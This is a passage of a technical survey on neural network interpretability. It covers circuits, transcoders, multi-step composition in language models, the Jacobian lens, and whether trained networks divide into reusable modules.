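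A channel's contribution can differ greatly from its activation. For example, a channel might respond strongly to grass that has no effect on the answer, or to a shape that counts against the answer. Melander and colleagues found that contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and became more concentrated in later layers. In early layers, channels that made strong positive contributions to the answer at some positions in the image tended to make strong negative ones at others. This link weakened in later layers.

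Contribution modes also matched object classes better than modes learned from activations, partly because Melander and colleagues calculated the contributions from the score of the winning class, so the contributions already contain information about it. Ablation is a fairer test. They removed 2 percent of the channels, chosen by their weight in the two modes most closely related to the class "black widow". Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while accuracy on other classes hardly changed. Across the classes they sampled, contribution modes identified the necessary channels more reliably than activation modes did.

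CODEC analyzes one layer at a time. It finds channels that work together across many images but, unlike the car detector's weights, doesn't show how a group in one layer produces a group in the next.

### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Even a circuit that works on every input may not be the only one that does. A network with two inputs, four hidden neurons and one output is enough to show this. It computes XOR, and its first two neurons form the gate from the parity example:

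h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), h₃ = ReLU(a − b), h₄ = ReLU(b − a)

score = ½(h₁ − 2h₂) + ½(h₃ + h₄)

The answer is 1 if the score is above ¼.

| Inputs | h₁ − 2h₂ | h₃ + h₄ | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an investigator sets h₃ and h₄ to zero, h₁ and h₂ still get every answer right. The score for one 0 and one 1 falls to ½, but that is still above the cutoff. The investigator might conclude that the network counts the ones and makes a correction if there are two. Someone who sets h₁ and h₂ to zero instead will also find every answer right, but might conclude that the network checks for "a without b" and "b without a". The two circuits share no neurons and follow different algorithms, yet each reproduces all of the network's answers.

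Stricter tests show that both explanations are incomplete, because the network runs both algorithms and adds the results. Each circuit has a faithfulness of only ½ by the measure that Arora and colleagues used, applied to the score on inputs with a single 1. Removing either circuit leaves a ratio of ½, whereas removing a complete circuit would leave 0. All four neurons together have a faithfulness of 1, and removing them leaves 0.

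A replacement model can be wrong in a way that these tests don't detect. Suppose a network has only h₁ and h₂, and a researcher trains a transcoder on the four possible inputs. The transcoder could learn h₃ and h₄ instead, because h₃ + h₄ equals h₁ − 2h₂ on all four. It would reconstruct the output perfectly and be sparser, since h₁ and h₂ are both active when a and b are both 1, while h₃ and h₄ are both zero. Training would therefore favour features for "a without b" and "b without a", although neither neuron in the network detects either one.

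An intervention can expose the mistake if it uses values outside the training data. For example, setting both inputs to ½ gives h₁ − 2h₂ = 1 but h₃ + h₄ = 0. Ameisen and colleagues accept that a transcoder with no error on its training data could still have learned a different function. They hope that varied training data and having to match every layer make this less likely, but they rely on interventions to check.

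Two accounts of how language models add may be an example of this problem. In the August 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task show something more like a lookup table, with a feature for each kind of pair. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that transcoders "shatter" geometric structures because their training rewards them for preserving information but not shape.

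Ameisen and colleagues reply in part that lookup features are to be expected, because no single feature can detect a sum in one step. Suppose a feature should fire for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but not for other sums. Its input before the threshold is one number that depends on the first addend plus another that depends on the second, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are positive, at least one of the other two must be positive too, and the feature will also fire for a sum of 4 or 6. The same constraint applies to the model's own neurons, so some intermediate step is necessary. Ameisen and colleagues also think the two accounts largely agree, since both combine a rough estimate of the size of the answer with its exact last digit. But some important features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, don't fit the trigonometric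 account.

A second disagreement involves a mechanism researchers had already partly worked out. Given a sentence about a war that lasted from 1711 to "17", GPT-2 Small completes the second year so that it is later than the first. An earlier study found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it, whatever the starting year is. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder trained on the same model. Some of its features promote large numbers regardless of the starting year, so they would promote 62 even after 90. Another feature is active only for starting years ending in 06 to 14 and promotes endings between about 10 and 30. A third promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

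These narrow features could add up to the general rule that the neurons follow, or the transcoder could have replaced the rule with special cases. Goodfire selected the features from a graph for 1711 alone, which favours features that specialise in numbers near 11. Graphs for many starting years would show whether other features cover the rest of the range, and suppressing a few features in GPT-2 would show whether the model relies on them separately.

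## Whether later layers build on and reuse earlier results

The case for building blocks assumes that a network computes simple results first and combines them later, and that it can use one result for several purposes. An ear detector that feeds both a dog detector and a cat detector would fit both assumptions. But a network can satisfy either one alone. It might chain several steps whose results have no other use, or it might look up many facts at once and make them available to any later layer.

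### The shared running vector

In the digit classifier, the second hidden layer receives only the first layer's 16 activations, so all its information about the image has to come through them. The residual stream removes this bottleneck in a transformer:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream that enters layer ℓ at one position in the text, a(ℓ) is what the layer's attention adds, and m(ℓ) is what its neurons add. Applying the equation repeatedly gives

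h(ℓ) = h(0) + a(0) + m(0) + … + a(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ−1)

Layer 40 receives the original word and the outputs of all earlier layers as one sum. It can use something that layer 3 added even if layers 4 to 39 didn't use it, as long as none of them cancelled it. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers, which suggests that such reuse is practical. So 80 layers could form a chain of 80 steps, but they could also work side by side, each using little more than the input and adding its own contribution to the answer.

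A layer cannot use the output of a later layer, so a chain of five dependent steps needs at least five successive operations in the stack.

### Two steps or one lookup

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked for intermediate results in 18 tasks that a person would do in two steps. One task is to find the antonym of an English word and translate it into Spanish, so "bogus" becomes "authentic" and then "auténtico". Others are to find the birth year of a film's director, or to add 100 to a number and double the result. The model saw ten solved examples and had to answer without writing out any working.

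Models often failed to combine steps even when they could do each one separately. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 got 20 to 100 percent of these cases wrong, depending on the task. On four representative tasks, the failure rate fell from 72 percent for the 1-billion-parameter version to 39 percent for the 405-billion-parameter one, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion.

Khandelwal and Pavlick used the *logit lens* to see how models got the right answers. It multiplies the residual stream partway through the network by the matrix that normally turns the final layer's output into a score for each token. If "authentic" ranks near the top in a middle layer and "auténtico" outranks it in a later layer, the model probably found the antonym first and then translated it into Spanish. Khandelwal and Pavlick scored each example as 1 divided by the intermediate answer's best rank, so first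 place scores 1 and tenth place scores 0.1.

The antonym appeared in nearly every correct answer to the Spanish task, while the director almost never appeared in the film task. Across all the examples analyzed, 82 percent scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the intermediate answer was usually either clearly absent or clearly present. That figure combines both groups, and there is no general rate at which models skip the intermediate step because the rate depends heavily on the task. Skipping the step was not a sign of failure, since accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate answer appeared.

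The logit lens can miss a result that the model stores in a different format from its output, so a low score doesn't prove that the model skipped a step. But a second decoding method gave broadly similar results, and an intervention supported the distinction. Khandelwal and Pavlick took the internal state from a run that translated one word's antonym into German and inserted it into a run that translated another word's antonym into Spanish. Where the intermediate answer was visible, this weakened the original Spanish answer and strengthened the Spanish translation of the first word's antonym. The inserted state had supplied a new antonym and the rest of the network had translated it, which is good evidence of a hierarchy for this task.

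The direct route was more common when a single fixed shift led from the input's vector to the answer's vector. If adding the same list of numbers to every film's vector gets close to the right year, the model doesn't need to identify the director. Across tasks, how well such a shift fitted explained about 65 percent of the variation in how often the intermediate answer appeared. This figure may overstate the link, because directors' birth years fall in a narrow range and probably have similar vectors, so one shift could get close to all of them without distinguishing between films.

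The two routes can also coexist, as in the Dallas example. When the second step fails, a model may give the intermediate answer instead of the final one. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-step questions. The models recalled nearly all the separate facts but correctly answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions in the first wording. A typical mistake was to answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

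Much larger models have the same trouble with facts they have memorised. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with reasoning switched off. The models combined two memorised facts correctly 37 to 64 percent of the time and chains of four or more at most 12 percent of the time, although they had memorised every fact. When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names, they got chains of up to three facts right at least 94 percent of the time. They can evidently chain steps in a single pass, so the weakness has more to do with where they store the facts.

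### Calling the same lookup twice

An ordinary transformer runs each layer once per token, in a fixed order, so it can't call an earlier layer again the way a program can call a subroutine. Suppose its early layers store the capital of Denmark and retrieve it when the word "Denmark" appears in the input. If a question asks instead for the capital of Hamlet's country, the model may not identify Denmark until a middle layer, after the layers that store the capital have run. The model then needs a second copy of the fact in its later layers.

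Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found this problem in eight-layer transformers that they trained from scratch. They invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts linking them, and trained the model on every fact. They also trained it on 273,600 two-step questions, but kept 5 percent of the facts out of those questions. They then tested new combinations:

| First fact used in two-step training | Second fact used in two-step training | Ordinary transformer | Transformer that runs the same layers twice |
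| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| No | Yes | Improves later | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of the intermediate entity with one from a different fact about the same entity. Early in training this usually ruined the answer, but it worked increasingly often as the model got better at new combinations. The model had moved from a separate code for each context to a common one that the second step could use, whichever fact it came from.

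The second step doesn't become reusable in the same way. For a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output, so the upper layers never learn to look that fact up. Running the same four layers twice fixes this, because the second pass can look up any fact the first pass can. It also makes the format consistent, with the cosine similarity between the intermediate entity's representations halfway through the network and near the input rising from about 0 to 0.81. On questions in ordinary language, the improvement was smaller but still large.

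Later layers in an ordinary transformer can reuse an earlier *result* but not the *procedure* that produced it. This distinction matters when explaining a network by analogy with a program, because an investigator may find the same lookup in two places and have to explain each copy.

The training objective can also affect whether a model learns a stepwise solution and keeps it. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested models on harder questions, whose intermediate entity appeared in no two-step training example. A standard transformer and an ordinary looped one answered almost none of them. Two versions of a new looped design, which passes the intermediate entity to the second loop in the same form as an input word, answered nearly all of them when trained only to predict answers. When the new design was trained to predict every token, as real language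 models are, its accuracy rose and then declined as the second step deteriorated, even though the model still knew both facts.

### What the second half of a language model does

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested whether deep models use their later layers for further steps. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B while it processed grade-school maths problems, and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping an early layer changed them a great deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less and had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top.

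The late layers still mattered for the next token. The logit lens showed the model's predictions approaching their final form from about the midpoint onward. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next token instead of producing results for further use. This counts against both hierarchy and reuse in those layers, but both could still occur in the first half.

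They also looked for extra depth on harder problems. If eₗ is the effect of skipping layer l, their *depth score* is

d = (1 × e₁ + 2 × e₂ + … + L × e_L) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_L)

In a four-layer network with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. If a harder question reversed the effects, the score would rise to 3. In the real models, the score didn't rise with the number of facts a question required or the difficulty of a maths problem. The maths result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the solutions in that dataset show their working, so a harder problem may take more words without needing more steps per word.

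Finally, they trained linear maps from the layers of a small Qwen model to those of a separately trained one about nine times as large. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads a similar computation over more layers instead of adding new steps. Both models could still be building on earlier results within that computation.

Later studies mostly agree. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) confirmed the split between early composition and late refinement, and found that larger models make effective use of about the same proportion of their layers as smaller ones. In protein models, *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) also found that predictions converge with depth, and that they settle relatively early in some of the largest models.

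*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) proposes that most layers in language models behave like members of an ensemble, making similar corrections whose errors partly cancel. The squared error of an average of n independent estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so each additional layer of this kind helps less than the one before. If layers work this way, there is little reason to expect each of them to have a distinct intermediate job.

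Removing layers also gives the remaining ones an unfamiliar input, which weakens these tests. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) measured this effect in a model that applies the same blocks repeatedly. Cutting the computation short made the model's predictions much worse, but 48 percent of the damage came from changes in the residual stream's statistics rather than from the loss of distinct computation. The model was undertrained, so the percentage may not apply elsewhere.

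Late refinement is not inevitable either. When Csordás and colleagues trained models from scratch on maths problems, later steps did use more depth. The effect was stronger in a design that shares weights between layers. This fits Zhang and colleagues' success with running the same layers twice.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's experiments from July 2026 give a different picture of the middle and later layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for internal representations of words that Claude models might say, whether or not the models are about to say them. They used the *Jacobian lens*, a sensitivity method applied to internal states.

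A *Jacobian* is a table of gradients, with one row for each output and one column for each input. Here the inputs are the numbers in the residual stream at layer ℓ, and the outputs are the numbers in the final layer's residual stream, at the same position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the table over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), with t′ ≥ t

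Multiplying a current state by J(ℓ) estimates its typical effect on the final layer. The model's usual output matrix, W, then turns this into a score for every token:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

The softmax converts scores into probabilities, and norm applies the model's usual rescaling to the vector. Each token has a direction at each layer, called its *J-lens vector*. The logit lens is the special case in which J(ℓ) leaves the vector unchanged. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that the Jacobian lens comes from the model's own local linear behaviour, whereas some similar tools are trained to predict the output.

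Including later positions matters because a model often retrieves a fact before it has to output it. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it can retrieve "basketball" at "Jordan", four words before the end of the prompt. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, Neel Nanda attributes most of the measured advantage over the logit lens to these later positions.

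Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt, but it can also hide effects that depend on context. If a direction raises a word's score at a rate of 2 in half the prompts and lowers it at a rate of 2 in the other half, the average is 0 and the lens misses the effect. The lens also covers only single tokens. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, an investigator who sees "photo" can't tell whether the model is representing photographs or the start of "photoperiodism". Like any gradient, the lens describes small changes, so interventions that use its directions give stronger evidence.

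### Intermediate answers in order

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" vectors and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

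Swapping the intermediate result took effect earlier than swapping the answer directly, by a median of about 17 percent of the network's depth. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, in which the model gets the answer in one step. For a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model could add a general "French" direction to a "capital city" direction and get Paris. Swapping France for another country would then work only because the representations of France and Paris overlap, and swapping Paris directly should work at the same depth. Nanda found this evidence convincing and replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. On some of his prompts, however, the two swaps were about equally effective, so the one-step explanation may be right for those.

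Arithmetic gives the clearest case of a hierarchy. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answered 49, and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 ranked first at successively later layers. The three numbers became distinct from one another only about 70 percent of the way through the network. Swapping internal states between runs confirmed that the numbers at those depths affected the answer.

This is hard to reconcile with a second half that only refines the prediction of the next word. However, the models differ, and most words in a text don't need a chain of calculations, so layers that occasionally combine earlier results could appear, on average, only to refine the prediction. The words picked out by the lens also account for less than 10 percent of the variation in activations. Csordás and colleagues measured the overall size of the change in each layer's contribution, and this measure could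 give little weight to such a small part.

### One representation, several uses

Gurnee and colleagues call the part of an activation that a few J-lens vectors can reproduce the *J-space*. To find out whether different computations read the same representation there, they wrote prompts that asked different things about France and made the same swap in each. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* lists the results of replacing France with China:

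| Question | Answer after the swap |
| --- | --- |
| Capital | Beijing |
| Language | Chinese |
| Continent | Asia |
| Currency | Yuan |

A vector that only promoted one answer couldn't do this, so each computation must have used the new country as the input to its own operation. But the prompts already contained the word "France", so this experiment is evidence of a shared store but not of a hierarchy. The spider experiment shows that the model can also put results it has computed into the same store.

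The France example worked better than average. Gurnee and colleagues tried 16 questions about countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 swaps each. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. Failures were concentrated where the original concept was weak in the lens, which could mean either that the model was using another representation or that the lens had found the wrong direction.

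The weights also look suited to sharing results. In the middle layers, the next layer of neurons amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but amplified the output directions of individual neurons hardly more than random ones. Nanda compares a consistent direction for each concept to a clear interface between parts of a program, which is useful if many circuits write and read the concept but unnecessary if two circuits communicate only with each other. He also notes that the lens finds the variables a model stores, not the algorithms that compute them.

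### Computation outside the shared store

Gurnee and colleagues next suppressed the J-space by removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. With the strongest suppression, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Summaries, translations and sonnets also got much worse. The model still wrote fluently, classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It did better on maths problems when it could write out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

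Some abilities don't depend on this store, even when the relevant concept is in it. Gurnee and colleagues had a model read a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the store. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It must have had another representation of the language that the swap didn't change.

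In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at a consistent width, which requires it to keep track of how many characters it has used. The lens showed no such count during this task, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the length of a line, the count appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The line-breaking computation may still have several steps, but it doesn't pass its results through the store that the lens can read.

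For concepts that do pass through the J-space, this shared store affects the model's answers more than its size suggests. Gurnee and colleagues built separate representations of intermediate answers by averaging activations over prompts that implied them, without using the lens. The J-space accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the variation in these representations. Swapping that part changed the answer as expected in 61 percent of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 percent. When they swapped the remainder but held the J-space part at its original value, the rate fell to 6 percent. The remainder therefore affected these answers mostly by changing what later layers wrote into the J-space.

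## Whether trained networks divide into modules

A shared store lets several computations use the same result, but the computations could still be mixed together in the same neurons and weights. If each computation has its own module, an investigator can study one module at a time, as with Simon's nearly decomposable systems. Whether trained networks have modules depends on how "module" is defined. Researchers have looked for groups of neurons strongly connected to one another, for sets of weights that can do a subtask by themselves, and for components that can replace a whole classifier without changing its decisions.

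### Groups of strongly connected neurons

The simplest test looks only at the weights and never runs the network. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated each neuron as a point and joined neurons in adjacent layers by lines. The strength of a line is the absolute value of the weight between the two neurons. They then divided the neurons into groups X₁, X₂, …, Xₖ and calculated the *normalised cut*:

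n-cut = cut(X₁)/vol(X₁) + cut(X₂)/vol(X₂) + … + cut(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ)

Here cut(X) is the total strength of the lines that leave group X. The quantity vol(X) adds up the strengths of all the lines at each neuron in the group, so a line inside the group counts twice. A low n-cut means the groups are nearly separate.

Suppose neurons A and B feed neurons C and D. The weights from A to C and from B to D are 3, and the weights from A to D and from B to C are 1. Each neuron's weights add up to 4, so the groups {A, C} and {B, D} each have a volume of 8. The weights between the groups add up to 2, so the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. If all four weights were 2, the n-cut would be 4/8 + 4/8 = 1. Checking every possible division of a real network would take far too long, so the researchers used a standard algorithm, spectral clustering, to find a good one.

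A network with mostly zero weights can have a fairly low n-cut by chance. The researchers therefore compared each network with copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer. If the original has a lower n-cut than all its copies, training has probably arranged the weights into groups.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which the 2021 paper replaced, applied this test to small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Pruning had set 90 percent of their weights to zero. The researchers divided each network into four groups and compared it with 320 shuffled copies:

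| Images | Networks with a lower n-cut than all their copies | Same, trained with dropout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout had a higher n-cut than all of their copies. These networks classified only about 42 percent of new images correctly, but low accuracy doesn't explain the result, because the networks trained with dropout were no more accurate. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, which discourages neurons from relying on only a few inputs, so one might have expected it to weaken the groups.

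Even the networks that passed were far from dividing into separate modules. On clothing, the average n-cut was 1.88, compared with 1.99 for the shuffled copies and at least 2.3 for untrained networks.

The groups also don't need to have a describable function. In another experiment, ten networks memorised random labels for 3,000 images of pure noise. All ten passed the test, and their average n-cut was again 1.88. That task has no sensible subtasks, so the groups must have formed for some other reason.

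The 2021 tests used twelve groups and covered larger networks. Filan and colleagues found that six well-known classifiers trained on ImageNet were all more clusterable than 99 percent of their shuffled copies. A mid-sized network trained on CIFAR-10 usually failed unless its training included both dropout and pruning. Networks for photographs can therefore have clusters despite the poor CIFAR-10 result from 2020, and the training method matters at least as much as the images.

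Another experiment used a task that should favour separate groups. Each image showed two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. It could process the two digits separately until the final addition. Networks trained on this task differed more from their shuffled copies than did networks that saw the same digit class twice and only had to name it, but their n-cuts were no lower. The task's parallel structure had at most a modest effect on the wiring.

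### Weights that can do a subtask alone

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber tried to identify modules by their function. They looked for modules among individual weights because two functions can use the same neurons but different weights.

They trained a network on a whole task and froze its weights. They then gave each weight wᵢ a switch bᵢ and trained only the switches, using examples of one subtask:

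weight used = wᵢ × bᵢ, where bᵢ is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)) and 0 otherwise

loss = error on the subtask + α(l₁ + l₂ + … + lₙ)

Training adjusts the scores lᵢ. They start at about 2.2, which gives each switch a 90 percent chance of being on. The second term of the loss pushes every score down, so a weight tends to stay on only if the subtask needs it. After training, the module consists of the weights whose probability of being on is above ½. The switches have to be fully on or off because a mask that could rescale the weights might create a new function instead of finding an existing one.

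A network passes the *specialisation* test if it uses different weights for different jobs, and the *reuse* test if it uses the same weights for the same job wherever that job occurs.

To test for specialisation, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two numbers and output the last two digits of the result, with an extra input indicating which operation to perform. The two operations shared many weights in the input and output layers but fewer in between, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When a feedforward network kept only its addition weights, it tended to add even when the input indicated multiplication.

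For reuse, they gave networks four numbers, a, b, c and d, and asked for a + b and c + d. An efficient network would learn addition once and use it twice. The table shows the accuracy of a feedforward network and of an LSTM, a recurrent network that works over several steps:

| Weights kept | Feedforward: a + b | Feedforward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
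| Only those for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except those for a + b | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

Guessing would be right 1 percent of the time. Both networks had learned addition twice, in almost entirely separate weights. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reusing one adder is difficult because the network has to bring both pairs of numbers to the same neurons in the same format, and the weights that move the numbers also tend to change their format.

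The same thing happened when a network learned a series of digit tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled. The network used unused weights for each new task until none were left, although it could have learned a new first layer that unscrambled the pixels and passed them to the existing later layers.

Csordás and colleagues also tested LSTMs and transformers on SCAN, in which a network has to turn commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". They first trained the networks on all the commands, then trained a mask on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other verbs appeared in every kind of combination. If a network had a general rule for "twice", the mask should have kept the weights needed for "jump twice". The masked networks did badly on such commands, and in the LSTM the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for "JUMP". This suggests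 that the networks had separate weights for particular combinations. However, the penalty on the number of weights could also have led the mask to keep a shortcut that was good enough for the subset and discard a more general mechanism.

### Looking for the parts of a task

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) used a similar masking method and got more favourable results. In one task, a network saw four images with two shapes each. In three of them, one shape was inside the other and touching it. The network had to pick the image that broke this rule. It could check "inside" and "contact" separately and combine the answers, or it could learn a single template for the whole arrangement.

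Researchers trained a mask to find the weights for "inside", then tested those weights on two kinds of puzzle. The odd image broke only the "inside" condition in the first kind and only the "contact" condition in the second. If the network has an "inside" module, the selected weights should do better on the first kind, and the network without them should do better on the second. If the network learned a single template instead, each should do equally well on both kinds.

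The image classifier ResNet50 and the small language model BERT-Small mostly behaved as if they had modules. The language tasks involved grammatical agreement, and the two conditions were whether the subject was singular or plural and whether the verb was. ResNet50's results were mixed when the rule combined "contact" with the number of shapes. It seemed to have a small module for contact but to spread the number check over many weights.

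A search over millions of switches can sometimes find a working subnetwork even among random weights, so Lepori and colleagues repeated the procedure on untrained networks. All the language results differed significantly from those of the random networks, but three of the six ResNet50 results, including the one for number, did not. BERT-Small also had more consistent modules when pretrained on ordinary text, but similar pretraining made no clear difference for images.

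These findings are compatible with the failure of reuse. "Inside" and "contact" are different jobs, so separate weights for them are evidence of specialisation. Each network used its "contact" check for only one purpose, so the experiment couldn't show whether the same weights would have been reused for a second.

Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, started with tasks whose structure they knew. In the simplest task, two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and the other two outputs only on the other two inputs. To see whether trained networks reflected this structure, the researchers multiplied the absolute weights along each path from an input to an output and added up the products. The paths between unrelated inputs and outputs were clearly weaker in networks with one hidden layer, but not in networks with two or three. The deeper networks still gave the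 right answers, so the unneeded paths must have stayed inactive or their effects must have cancelled out.

In another task, all the information could pass through three intermediate values and then two, but the trained networks used almost all their neurons, however many they had.

The structure appeared only after pruning. Patil and colleagues repeatedly removed the neurons with the least effect on the loss and retrained the network until it could no longer recover its accuracy. They did the same with individual weights. They then grouped the neurons in each layer by which later neurons they fed into, and merged groups in adjacent layers if most of the groups' connections were to each other.

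In networks trained to identify two digits shown side by side, this method recovered two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials. In a harder task, the two digits were inputs to three logical functions. The method usually found the three output modules, and in deeper networks it also found the two modules that identified the digits. It rarely sorted the neurons in the middle layers correctly.

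As with weight-sparse training, the pruned network differs from the original, so these results are better evidence about the task than about what ordinary training produces. The method's definition of reuse is also narrower than that of Csordás and colleagues. It counts an intermediate result as reused if it has two or more outgoing connections, which doesn't require one procedure to handle different inputs.

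### One component for each class

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, proposed a definition of when a classifier can be split up without changing what it does. Their method makes one component per class, which is a pruned copy of the network that scores only that class. The class with the highest score wins. If Sᵢ is the set of units in component i and S is the set of units in the whole network, the split has to meet three conditions:

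- fidelity: P(new label ≠ original label, given an input near a class boundary) ≤ ε
- overlap: |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / |Sᵢ ∪ Sⱼ| ≤ γ for every pair of components
- size: |Sᵢ| / |S| ≤ 1 − η for every component

Lee and colleagues set ε to 0.1, γ to 0.5 and η to 0.3. The fidelity condition covers only inputs near a decision boundary because a small change to the network is most likely to alter the label there. Nobody can calculate the exact distance to a boundary in a large network, so they used the 20 percent of inputs with the smallest gap between the two highest class scores.

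A split can easily meet one condition by failing another. A standard pruning method changed the label for only 1 percent of the boundary inputs, but its components overlapped by 99 percent, so it had kept nearly the same network for every class. Lee and colleagues' own method learns a mask for each component, using extra examples very close to the boundaries. It gave these results:

| Network | Task | Labels changed near boundaries | Largest overlap | Passes |
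| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-small | 14 encyclopedia categories | 5.2% | 0.36 | Yes |
| BERT-small | 4 news categories | 21.3% | 0.40 | No |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 images | Over the limit | Within the limit | No |
| DeiT-small (a vision transformer) | CIFAR-10 images | Over the limit | Within the limit | No |

Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers largely preserve their decisions when split up, while vision models often don't. The evidence is thin, because the same small language model passed on one task and failed on the other, and both vision models used the same set of images. The results also depend on the thresholds, since the news classifier would have passed with ε at 0.25. A failure shows only that this method didn't find a suitable split.

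The overlap condition rules out near-copies but still allows components to share many units. If two components each keep a random half of the units, they share a quarter of the network and together cover three quarters, which gives an overlap of 0.33. The encyclopedia classifier's components each kept half, so an overlap of 0.36 means that the most similar pair had about 53 percent of their units in common.

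Splitting a classifier by class is a poor test for building blocks. If one ear detector feeds both the dog class and the cat class, the components for both classes need it, so their overlap rises. A network made entirely of reusable detectors could therefore fail this test. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that the vision results arise because image classes share many features.

Shared features and class-specific weights can exist in the same network. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on CIFAR-10 with one class left out, and the resulting networks did much worse on that class but only slightly worse on the others. Networks without the weights for airplanes tended to classify airplanes as birds or ships, which also often have blue backgrounds.

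### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network could lack both specialisation and reuse and still give perfect answers. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture. Plotting a hidden neuron's activation at every pixel also produces a picture, so a person can see everything the neuron does.

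One skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing their favourites from 15 variations at a time. The networks that generated the images started small and gained neurons and connections over many generations. Kumar and colleagues produced the other skull by training the same architecture from random weights, using gradient descent, to copy the Picbreeder image.

In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight might open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained copy, the hidden neurons show irregular patchworks, and the picture becomes symmetric only at the output. Changing one weight distorts the skull in ways that make no sense.

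Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of structure a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network computes one idea, such as the shape of an eye socket, separately in different places. It is entangled because changing one feature also changes unrelated ones. They hypothesize that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, including in large models.

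The two networks have the same outputs, so an attribution method that satisfies implementation invariance can't distinguish them. The skulls also show that a network doesn't necessarily represent an obvious regularity in its task.

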